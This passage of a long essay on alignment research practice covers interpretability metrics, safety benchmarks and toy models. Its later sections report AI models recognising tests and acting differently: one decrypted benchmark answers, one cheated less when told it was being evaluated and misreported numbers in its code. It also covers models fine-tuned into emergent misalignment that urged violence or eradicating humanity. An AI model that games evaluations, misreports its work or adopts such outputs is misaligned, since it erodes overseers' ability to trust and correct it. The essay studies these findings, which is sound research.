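The same commenter wanted to find a club whose presenters had to reproduce a paper's results without looking at the original code. This would strengthen the routine's weakest step, where everyone says they understand, because a presenter who had misunderstood the paper would probably get the wrong numbers.

Other commenters disagreed about how much to read. One remembered the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advising new graduate students to spend months on a problem before reading the literature. Another had tried working without knowing what others were doing and mostly ended up "reinventing the wheel poorly in slow motion".

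### A newcomer's reply

A researcher posting as Loppukilpailija wrote *Part 2*, which he calls a rant about LessWrong's culture, shortly after starting on an alignment programme. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark about the null string, a paraphrase of Yudkowsky's complaint about safe, publishable problems, and the slogan "Focus on the Hard Part First". He took them together as an instruction to sit down and think about how to align a superintelligence. He couldn't, so he did either nothing or work only tangentially related to preventing disaster.

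Loppukilpailija connects each idea with a different mistake. Praise for reasoning from nothing discourages scholarship, and scorn for projects that are sure to end in a paper discourages projects of a manageable size. Readers can take the warning that trial and error will fail as a reason to ignore experiments. If they insist on starting with the hard part, they will not learn from easier versions of the problem. He changed his mind when he saw how people do alignment research in practice. They relied heavily on earlier work, ran experiments and made marginal improvements, which he decided was quite a good approach.

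He says he is describing how the ideas affected him, not what their authors meant, and he agrees with many of the points behind them. One person who replied agreed with him but thought the slogans contained some truth, and asked how researchers could test the hard part first. Another saw nothing in the slogans to discourage reading, and added that experiments are not always possible and that giving up on a problem for that reason does not help solve it.

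Loppukilpailija's account is good evidence that the warnings can backfire, but it does not show that they are false. Yudkowsky would deny that the work Loppukilpailija came to admire makes anyone safer. Still, items 39 and 41 of *AGI Ruin* work poorly as advice, because Yudkowsky says he does not know how to train the ability he values most. A newcomer who takes him seriously is therefore also playing a part, since they can copy only the outward signs of that ability, by starting from a blank page and looking down on people who publish.

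Watching working researchers helps only someone who watches the right ones. Benson-Tilsen tells newcomers that alignment research has no typical form. He thinks most people in the field do not do the real thing, and that those who do work in varied ways. A commenter asked what proper alignment research was, then, and listed recent results, including the finding that training a model where it can cheat makes it misaligned unless the training presents cheating as good. Loppukilpailija's state of mind would be the same whether he had learned to imitate the wrong people, as he may have if Benson-Tilsen is right, or was serving an ordinary apprenticeship, as he was if the commenter is right.

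### What an observer could see

*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by a former OpenAI researcher, raises the same difficulty about much more senior people. OpenAI researchers concerned with alignment helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The essay's author thinks the technique made ChatGPT easier to use and so helped speed up the whole industry. He writes that, as engineering, the papers are very hard to tell apart from what a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have produced.

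He suspects a good deal of motivated reasoning, because people can nearly always imagine some future in which their favourite project helps. But he admits it is hard to know exactly why any given person accepted an argument. He also thinks alignment researchers are more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of similar size.

Behaviour supports the charge of role-play only if role-players are more likely to show it than people who are curious about the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a critic thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a fellow is role-playing, and that 90 per cent of role-players finish with a small, tidy paper, compared with 80 per cent of curious people. Such a paper should raise the critic's estimate only to about 53 per cent. Now suppose instead that the fellow had an attractive result, ran a control that no reviewer would have asked for,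 and found that the result disappeared. If 5 per cent of role-players and 40 per cent of curious people would do that, the critic's estimate should fall from 50 per cent to 11.

Not running the control is much weaker evidence. On the same figures it should raise the estimate to only 61 per cent, and even that is too high for a beginner, who may never have learned to think of such controls. Money also confounds the evidence, since a fellow who drops a promising question when the stipend ends may simply need to pay the rent. In the last item of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that in a world likely to survive, key people would look for the flaws in their own plans instead of leaving that to others. Such self-criticism is a better sign than most, but newcomers who know that mentors look for it can add a paragraph of it to every paper.

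The most direct evidence comes from people describing themselves. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner recalls worrying about upvotes, about winning arguments and about whether someone would tear apart one of his posts in the comments. *What just happened?* describes its author's discovery that he had once strongly downvoted a post, he thinks because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He is horrified at how sycophantic he was. These admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, but they are memories, coloured by what the writers think now. They also come from people who stayed in the field long enough to look back on it, and Turner has since mentored MATS fellows. People who drifted away after one empty project are less likely to have written about their motives.

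Mentors who meet a fellow every week can see which results the fellow abandoned and which awkward controls the fellow ran. A stranger on a forum usually sees only the finished paper, and Yudkowsky can't have seen most of the field at work.

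## Papers, metrics and benchmarks copied without checking what they measure

Olah and Jermyn illustrate their complaint about interpretability metrics with a mistake that their own team at Anthropic made and later caught.

### The tanh penalty

The mistake concerned sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of "features", which researchers hope will each stand for something a person can recognise. An autoencoder has to reproduce the original activity accurately while keeping only a few features active at a time. Training usually limits the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's strength. This also pushes the autoencoder to understate every feature, which makes its copy of the activity less accurate.

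Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes, describes an attempt to fix this with a penalty based on the tanh function, which rises steadily at first and then levels off. In the simplest form of this penalty, raising a feature's strength from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.1, much the same as under L1. Raising it from 3 to 6 adds another 3 under L1 but only about 0.005 under tanh, so understating a strong feature barely lowers the tanh penalty.

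The team judged the result by how many features were active on average and how much of the language model's performance remained when the autoencoder's copy replaced the original activity. The tanh version offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin. A research fellow in week eight might well have written the paper at that point. But when the team looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret, and traced this to features that were active too often, some of them more than 10 per cent of the time.

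An average can easily hide how often each feature is active. Two autoencoders with 10,000 features can both average 50 active features per word. In the first, every feature is active on 0.5 per cent of words. In the second, 500 features are each active on 10 per cent of words and the other 9,500 are never active. The features in the first could be quite specific, whereas a feature that is active on one word in ten probably isn't.

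The researchers tried a wide range of settings, failed to fix the problem and put the idea aside. As Feynman asked, they published the fact that spoiled their result. The two scores had misled them, because neither measured whether a person could interpret the features. The tanh penalty may not have been to blame, and the team is using it again in a different set-up in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

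### Anscombe's quartet

Olah and Jermyn compare the problem to Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of 11 (x, y) pairs that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In all four, the mean of x is 9, the mean of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.816, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x, which predicts that y will be 13 when x is 20. Someone who plotted the points would make very different predictions.

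| Dataset | What a plot shows | Reasonable forecast for x = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Points scattered loosely around the line | About 13 |
| II | A smooth curve that peaks near x = 11 and then falls | About −1, if the curve continues |
| III | Ten points almost exactly on a shallower line, and one far above it at (13, 12.74) | About 11, if the odd point is an error |
| IV | Ten points at x = 8, and one at (19, 12.50) that accounts for the entire slope | Hardly any basis for one |

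Measuring the correlation to more decimal places would not help anyone tell these datasets apart. With 11 points, a plot shows the difference in seconds. An interpretability researcher may have thousands of features, too many for one plot, so a single score is more tempting, but it also leaves out more.

### When a standard measure is safe

Doctors can rely on a white blood cell count because earlier researchers discovered cells and spent many decades working out what the number means. According to Olah and Jermyn, mature fields can also rely on single numbers because they have narrowed down the possible answers. Physicists testing general relativity against a particular rival can look for a quantity for which the two theories predict different values. A physicist in the 1800s could not have designed such a test to find out what powers the Sun, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions.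 Interpretability researchers are closer to that physicist's position, and still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for.

Most researchers train in mature fields, where they learn that anyone who presents data in a familiar format is at least doing science. Newcomers with a machine-learning degree have good reason to believe this, because it was more or less true in machine learning. They can bring the same assumption to alignment research without role-playing.

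Olah and Jermyn suggest looking instead for the "signal of structure", a pattern so elaborate that it must come from the thing under study rather than from chance or the instrument. Robert Hooke did not need a significance test when he saw cells through his microscope, because neither noise nor a flawed lens could have produced anything so intricate. Olah and Jermyn point out that the cells would still have been convincing if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. This exception to Feynman's rule about publishing every result holds only for patterns as striking as Hooke's, so a fellow who finds three suggestive examples among hundreds cannot claim it.

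They also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Some look richly structured, but most of the structure comes from the picture. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random numbers and found that the maps could still look plausible, so looking closely at the results can't replace a control.

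### The dead salmon

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods have this weakness. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The neuroscientists wanted to show what can happen when an analysis doesn't correct for the number of spots it tests. If 10,000 spots with no real response are tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 should be expected to pass by chance.

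Méloux and colleagues took BERT, an older language model, and replaced its learned weights with random ones. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that it distinguished praise from criticism. Several of the main patterns in its activity correlated with the sentiment of the review, and a simple probe could predict the sentiment better than chance. Luck may explain some of this, but probably not all. Different words produce different activity even in a random network, so a probe can learn which activity goes with words like "dreadful".

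As a remedy, they propose applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network and counting how many do at least as well as the trained one. If n out of B copies do, the p-value is (n + 1)/(B + 1). They used 20 copies, so a trained network that beats them all gets a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If a single copy matches it, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is no longer significant.

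They then tried this on a larger set of 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing at every layer, but no layer passed the test against random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed, so the test doesn't reject everything. With 20 copies it is rather insensitive, though, so the failure on sentiment is weak evidence that BERT had learned nothing about it, especially as the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

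The fellow's lie detector was 92 per cent accurate but may have been responding to the length of the statements, which a random network's activity would probably reflect too. If a probe on random copies of the model also scored around 90 per cent, she would know, without rebuilding her data, that her result showed little about what the model had learned about lying.

Méloux and colleagues call this check "a very low bar". A probe can pass it by finding information that the network contains but never uses. They see a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same behaviour equally well. If two pathways through a network can each produce an answer on their own, two researchers may find different circuits that each seem to explain everything. They want researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer and to report how uncertain they are about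 it. A fellow can run the random copies in a day or two, but these broader recommendations are still a proposal.

### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

The same question about validity applies to benchmarks on a larger scale, because many laboratories report the same few scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave their paper, *Safetywashing*, the same main title as Scholl's essay, but they set out to measure whether a model's scores on safety benchmarks reflect anything beyond how capable it is.

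"Safetywashing" collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, the paper used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and the paper treated it as a capability score. It then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings.

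| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Reading comprehension, for research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Grasp of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
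| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between ability tests was 67.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The figures are outdated because they come from models of the Llama 3 generation, but anyone can repeat the calculation on newer ones.

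Their best example of a misleading metric is about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Many researchers use the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of two terms, one for miscalibration and one that shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time but always says it is 80 per cent sure. Its score is 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.07. Another model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says it is 60 per cent sure. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which is much worse. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure that uses only the miscalibration term.

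A high correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is invalid, since more capable models may have fewer misconceptions. In that case, Ren and colleagues advise working on something else, because the problem is likely to shrink as models improve anyway. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either. A fellow can avoid much of the confounding with capability by comparing two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues recognise this, but observe that once a benchmark becomes popular, people stop making such comparisons and report the scores of bigger models.

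The paper's conclusion that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research goes too far. Its data show that popular benchmarks fail to separate alignment from ability. A theorist who expects the worst failures to appear only in more advanced systems could accept that finding and blame the benchmarks rather than the theory.

### Later work on validity

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. If one model gets 80 per cent on a 200-question test and another gets 84, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 points, so the gap could easily be luck.

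Reviewers at leading conferences had accepted all 445 papers. A newcomer who copied a typical one would leave out the statistics, and might reasonably think that this is how people write benchmark papers. Omitting statistics is therefore not a sign of inexperience, though an experienced researcher has had more chances to learn better.

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which were dropped from the main analysis for technical reasons. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and for refusal and bias some correlations were close to zero or negative. A benchmark's format was about twice as strong a predictor as its subject of which other benchmarks it would agree with. Benchmarks that use a language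 model as the judge tended to agree with one another, whatever they were supposed to measure.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" out of prejudice or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias score that companies report for their recent releases.

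Weak agreement between bias benchmarks does not prove that they are poorly constructed, since "bias" may cover several separate things. Some benchmarks also behaved as intended. For example, tests of over-refusal, which penalise models for turning down harmless requests, ranked models in nearly the opposite order to tests of refusal.

Small samples can create false patterns as well as hide real ones. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, there appeared to be a trade-off: recognising that another agent's actions were harmless had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing to do harm oneself. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A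 fellow with a modest computing budget might test about seven models.

### Models that recognise the test

All of these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to believe. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model, during a web research test, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

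In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Li and colleagues also found a validity problem in earlier studies of this ability, which had taken their real conversations from a mixture of models. Every judge found transcripts from Claude models more like real use than those from other models, so the choice of models behind the transcripts could change which judge appeared most perceptive.

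A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions and argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless researchers say which kind of awareness they measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives a clear example of a change in behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7 per cent when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it.

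That experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It still suggests that a benchmark can underestimate cheating when a model knows it is being watched. The post also supports Olah and Jermyn's advice to look at the data. When peralice first skimmed the attempts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice thought the grader was wrong, but a closer reading showed that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code.

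### What the parts of a paper are for

An empirical safety paper usually has a threat model, a metric, a baseline, an ablation and a section on limitations. A newcomer can learn to include all five by reading a dozen papers, but including them doesn't ensure that they contribute to the paper's argument.

A threat model is an account of who or what might cause harm and how, so it should determine what researchers test. If the danger is an agent that hides sabotage from a monitor, some of the test agents need to know about the monitor and try to evade it. A paper may instead open with a paragraph on deceptive AI and then use whatever prompts were available. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 per cent of 210 safety benchmarks tested only for known risks chosen in advance. Such benchmarks are adequate for checking whether an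 old problem has returned, but they reveal little about failures nobody has anticipated.

A threat model can also go out of date. AdvGLUE is a language test with added typos, altered words and other tricks tuned to fool models of BERT's generation. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with capability was 65.5 per cent, against 61.7 per cent for the corresponding questions without the tricks, so the attacks no longer made it much different from an ordinary test. Someone who used AdvGLUE today because earlier papers did would be testing against attacks designed for older models.

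Researchers need to check the metric and the baseline together, as Wang and colleagues discovered with R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether each of 571 records of agents' behaviour is unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Of the records, 52.7 per cent are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

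The program that labels every record unsafe is a useful baseline because it shows how high a score is possible without any understanding. It also exposes a fault in F1, which gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, no better than guessing. Baselines are less useful when researchers choose them for being easy to beat. A new monitor may outperform a three-year-old model only because it is built on a newer one, so the fair comparison is with that newer model given a one-line instruction.

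In an ablation, researchers remove one ingredient of a method to find out whether it was responsible for the result. Anthropic's interpretability team used a technique called "ghost grads" to revive dead autoencoder features, meaning ones that have stopped responding. According to the 2024 notes from Transformer Circuits Thread, a bug had made the program treat every feature as dead at the start of training. The results got worse when the team removed the bug, so part of the benefit had come from the bug itself. Researchers who ablate only the parts they already believe in may never find an effect like this. Skipping an ablation can be reasonable if researchers say so, as the team did in 2025 when it shared its new set-up and noted that it had not extensively tested each choice.

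A limitations section should tell readers which conclusions they can't draw. Only 34 per cent of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specified the risks they left out. Many papers warn that the sample was small or that results may not generalise, but almost any paper could include that warning. A paper on a lie detector could more usefully say that all the lies in its data were short, so the detector may fail on long ones.

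It also helps to say how large a problem is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema examines the company's published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic disclosed that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, its judge found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The company acknowledged that this lowers its confidence in the results. But according to cheema, it offered little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction, so readers can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

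## Toy models and small demonstrations

A benchmark at least tests a model that people might use. A toy model is a deliberately much simpler system, which researchers build in the hope that what they learn from it carries over to a real one. A very small network can train in minutes on an ordinary computer, which suits a ten-week fellowship, but a fellow can fill a paper with results from such a network and still not know whether they apply to anything else.

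### What a toy model has to supply

Ship designers have long used small models successfully. To predict the waves that a 100-metre ship will make at 10 metres a second, they can tow a 4-metre copy through a tank at 2 metres a second. The wave pattern depends on the square of the speed divided by the length, which is 1 in both cases (10²/100 and 2²/4). Friction follows a different rule, so the designers calculate it separately.

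A toy neural network is evidence about a real one under similar conditions. Its builders need to say which features of the real system they kept and which they dropped, and give some reason to think the result does not depend on what they dropped. They seldom have a law as good as the one for waves, but they can put some of the missing features back and see whether the result still holds, or use the toy to predict something about real networks and then check the prediction.

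### Superposition in a very small network

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from a puzzle about real networks. Some neurons in image-recognition networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Interpretability researchers suspected that networks were storing more features than they had neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The drawback is that the combinations overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. Elhage and colleagues knew of no unambiguous demonstration that neural networks use superposition.

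They built about the simplest network in which it could happen. The input, x, is a list of n numbers, each standing for a feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter one, h, with only m numbers, and then rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a grid of weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, b is a set of adjustable constants, and ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the reconstruction loss:

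L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

This sums the squared errors over all inputs and features, weighting each feature's errors by its importance, Iᵢ. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU.

With 20 features and room for 5, the network without the ReLU always stored the 5 most important features and did not store the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. But as the features became sparser, it started to store more than 5, at first in opposite pairs.

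Storing two features in a single hidden number shows why sparsity matters. The network could reproduce the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, or it could store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If it stores both and only one is active, the ReLU removes the unwanted negative value and the network rebuilds both perfectly. It makes errors only when both are active and partly cancel out. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active a fraction p of the time. The average loss is p/3 − p²/4 for keeping one feature, and p²/3 for storing both with weights of 1 and −1 and no added constant.

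| How often each feature is active | Loss from keeping one feature | Loss from storing both as opposites |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Half the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 5 per cent of the time | 0.016 | 0.0008 |

Storing both is better when p is below 4/7. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so the network can store a second one with almost no added error. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, they found an abrupt switch between the two solutions, as they had predicted from the algebra.

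Elhage and colleagues' toy model keeps sparse features, fewer dimensions than features, and a simple nonlinear function, but drops language, depth and nearly everything else in a language model. The main reason to expect superposition to carry over to language models is that the trade-off between storing another feature and tolerating more interference does not depend on what the features represent. The researchers also found superposition each time they added back some complexity, by using larger networks, making features occur together, or having a network compute absolute values instead of just storing its inputs.

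"Toy Models of Superposition" is candid about its weaker results. In many of the networks, features arranged themselves into pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes, which the paper calls "too elegant to be true" and probably at least partly peculiar to the toy. Another version of the network used its hidden ReLU only when it had to, which the paper counts as "a significant mark against studying this toy model".

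### How the prediction has fared

Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, researchers should be able to unpack a real network's activity into a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Sparse autoencoders, for which Anthropic's team tried the tanh penalty, attempt this. In 2023 they produced recognisable features from a small language model with 512 neurons, including one that seemed to represent God.

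The next two years were disappointing. Different teams got different features from the same model, and features that had seemed precise turned out to respond to loosely related or unrelated text. Lie detectors built from these features generally did no better than simpler methods. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders for some everyday work. Interference remains a problem, and in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call it "a central issue" for going from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model more broadly.

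The central prediction, that real models represent more features than they have neurons, has held up better than the hope that researchers could use it to produce a clean list of those features. The difference matters because superposition can become an excuse. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older forum dialogue, one participant suggests that models may look messy because of superposition, and that better autoencoders might fix this. Another participant replies that this position is coherent, but that anyone who holds it has to defend the field by argument instead of pointing to its results so far.

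The same dialogue illustrates how incomplete those results were. Fellows at MATS had explained about 77 per cent of what one component of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, was doing, or 30 to 40 per cent under a stricter version of the explanation. The sceptical participant roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5, and so could leave out the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous. The other participant doubted that so much had to be explained, because the important differences might be concentrated in a few places.

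### A copy that keeps only the set-up

Elhage and colleagues published a code notebook that reproduces some of their diagrams. A fellow could change it to draw the features from an exponential distribution instead of a uniform one, and have new diagrams within a week. This could be a worthwhile check, since Elhage and colleagues say that the uniform distribution was an arbitrary choice and that an exponential one would also be natural. But she would need to say which of the original conclusions the change might overturn. If she can't, she is reusing the equations without addressing the puzzle about real neurons that made them interesting.

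She could easily leave out the controls too. The network without a ReLU is included because superposition should not appear in it, and the algebra is meant to explain why superposition appears in the network with a ReLU. If her new diagrams show heptagons, she would need similar checks to tell whether they come from the exponential distribution or from a training run that got stuck. Elhage and colleagues warn that the smallest networks are hard to train well, and for some diagrams they trained 1,000 networks and showed the best.

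Reusing the set-up is not a fault in itself. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a version with 1,000 features to study a different subject, how network performance changes with size. Olah and colleagues returned to toy models because they had met an obstacle in real ones. The sceptic in the dialogue, whose partner was supervising MATS fellows, wanted those fellows to do something immediately useful or test the field's main hopes, rather than extend mediocre results to bigger models.

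### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also keep a real network and simplify what they do to it. In early 2025 Betley, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes. When they asked it about other subjects, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It gave troubling answers to about 20 per cent of the non-coding questions, according to the news report *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

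Two controls strengthen the finding by narrowing down what caused the misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough. Nor did a model fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, so insecure code alone was not enough either. The difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

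Evans said in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the team also saw the effect after training a model on number sequences that included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, if the test prompts were formatted like the training data. This version seems more fragile. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports a replication that found the effect with insecure code but not with the "evil numbers".

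The result also surprised experts, who failed to predict it in a survey registered in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Few demonstrations can show that their results were surprising, because people tend to remember having expected a result once they know it.

A critic would question the artificial training data, since no sensible company would deliberately train its assistant on 6,000 pieces of sabotaged code. Later researchers have partly answered this objection. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which reward hacking during a company's ordinary training produced the effect, though nobody had written malicious examples.

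Other researchers have looked for the cause of emergent misalignment. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, suggests that training rewards malice in one area and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but that misbehaving in general is a measurably more stable and efficient solution. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. Each of these follow-ups could have produced evidence against an explanation.

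### "Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?"

Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether the training data had to be harmful. Bostock asked Claude for correct, harmless answers with a scatological theme. For example, the answer to a question about how a farmer might improve crop yield was to spread manure. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 of these, using the default settings. The fine-tuned and original models then each answered the eight questions from the original study 200 times, and another model scored the answers for harmfulness. The project took an afternoon of a holiday, and Claude wrote most of the code.

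Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmless, but it gave harmful ones much more often than the original model. It said it wanted to hack into government systems and encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which can produce toxic fumes. Bostock concluded that "pretty much anything" could trigger emergent misalignment.

Evans replied in the comments that he could not tell exactly what the graph showed. He also said that fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers to these questions 1 to 2 per cent of the time. He suggested comparing the result with a model trained on ordinary answers to similar prompts. Bostock ran that control, and the scatological model was still clearly worse.

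Bostock then noticed a flaw in the control. Training had reduced the error on the scatological answers from about 6 units to 1, but on the ordinary answers only from about 3 to 1. The scatological model had therefore changed about two and a half times as much by this measure, and perhaps any equally large change would have caused similar misalignment. Another reader tested this by rewriting the answers in mystical language, so that the farmer's manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The model's starting error on these answers was even higher, about 7, but training on them caused less misalignment. The answers still mentioned excrement, so this is only weak evidence against Bostock's worry.

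The claim that "pretty much anything" would cause the effect was too strong. Secure code and a set of popular aesthetic preferences had not caused it, although unpopular preferences had. A worse problem was that two readers who tried to explain the pattern reached the same conclusion from opposite premises. One proposed that the model had seen too little well-behaved chatbot text early in training, so its good behaviour was easily lost. The other proposed that it had seen so much that it recognised the scatological answers as abnormal and began to play an evil chatbot. The second reader pointed out the contradiction and remarked that both of them found their own account plausible.

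This looks like the kind of project that critics of newcomers complain about, because Bostock borrowed the questions and the scoring method, changed one thing and published without a proper control. But Bostock also had a real question, described the project as an afternoon's work, shared the code and reported a fault in the control that nobody else had mentioned. Feynman would have objected to the first version of the graph but approved of most of what followed.

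One commenter also defended the crudeness. The title alludes to a 2020 paper, *Will Any Crap We Put into Graphene Increase Its Electrocatalytic Effect?*, written out of frustration with studies that added one exotic substance after another to graphene, a form of carbon, and reported that it had become a better catalyst. The paper reported that adding bird droppings worked better than many of the complicated recipes. The commenter argued that after such a demonstration "the mere presence of the phenomenon is no longer interesting", and researchers can move on to explaining it. The commenter thought a more respectable paper that tested several datasets would have encouraged people to test several more.

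The field has only partly moved on from collecting examples. In October 2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examined whether the same internal mechanism was responsible for misalignment in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of unrelated prompts. That is the sort of question the commenter wanted. But a month later Domingues and colleagues complained that researchers kept adding new ways to induce the effect while measuring it much as Betley and colleagues had, often with fewer than ten questions. Their list of such demonstrations includes the scatological answers, which were a joke about piling up examples.

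Domingues and colleagues propose a remedy that goes beyond better questions. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets using the same procedure, and trained a matching harmless control for all but one of the datasets. They then scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, using 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways, so researchers would learn little about what had happened to a model by fine-tuning it on another dataset and measuring only the overall rate. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

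### The Projection Problem

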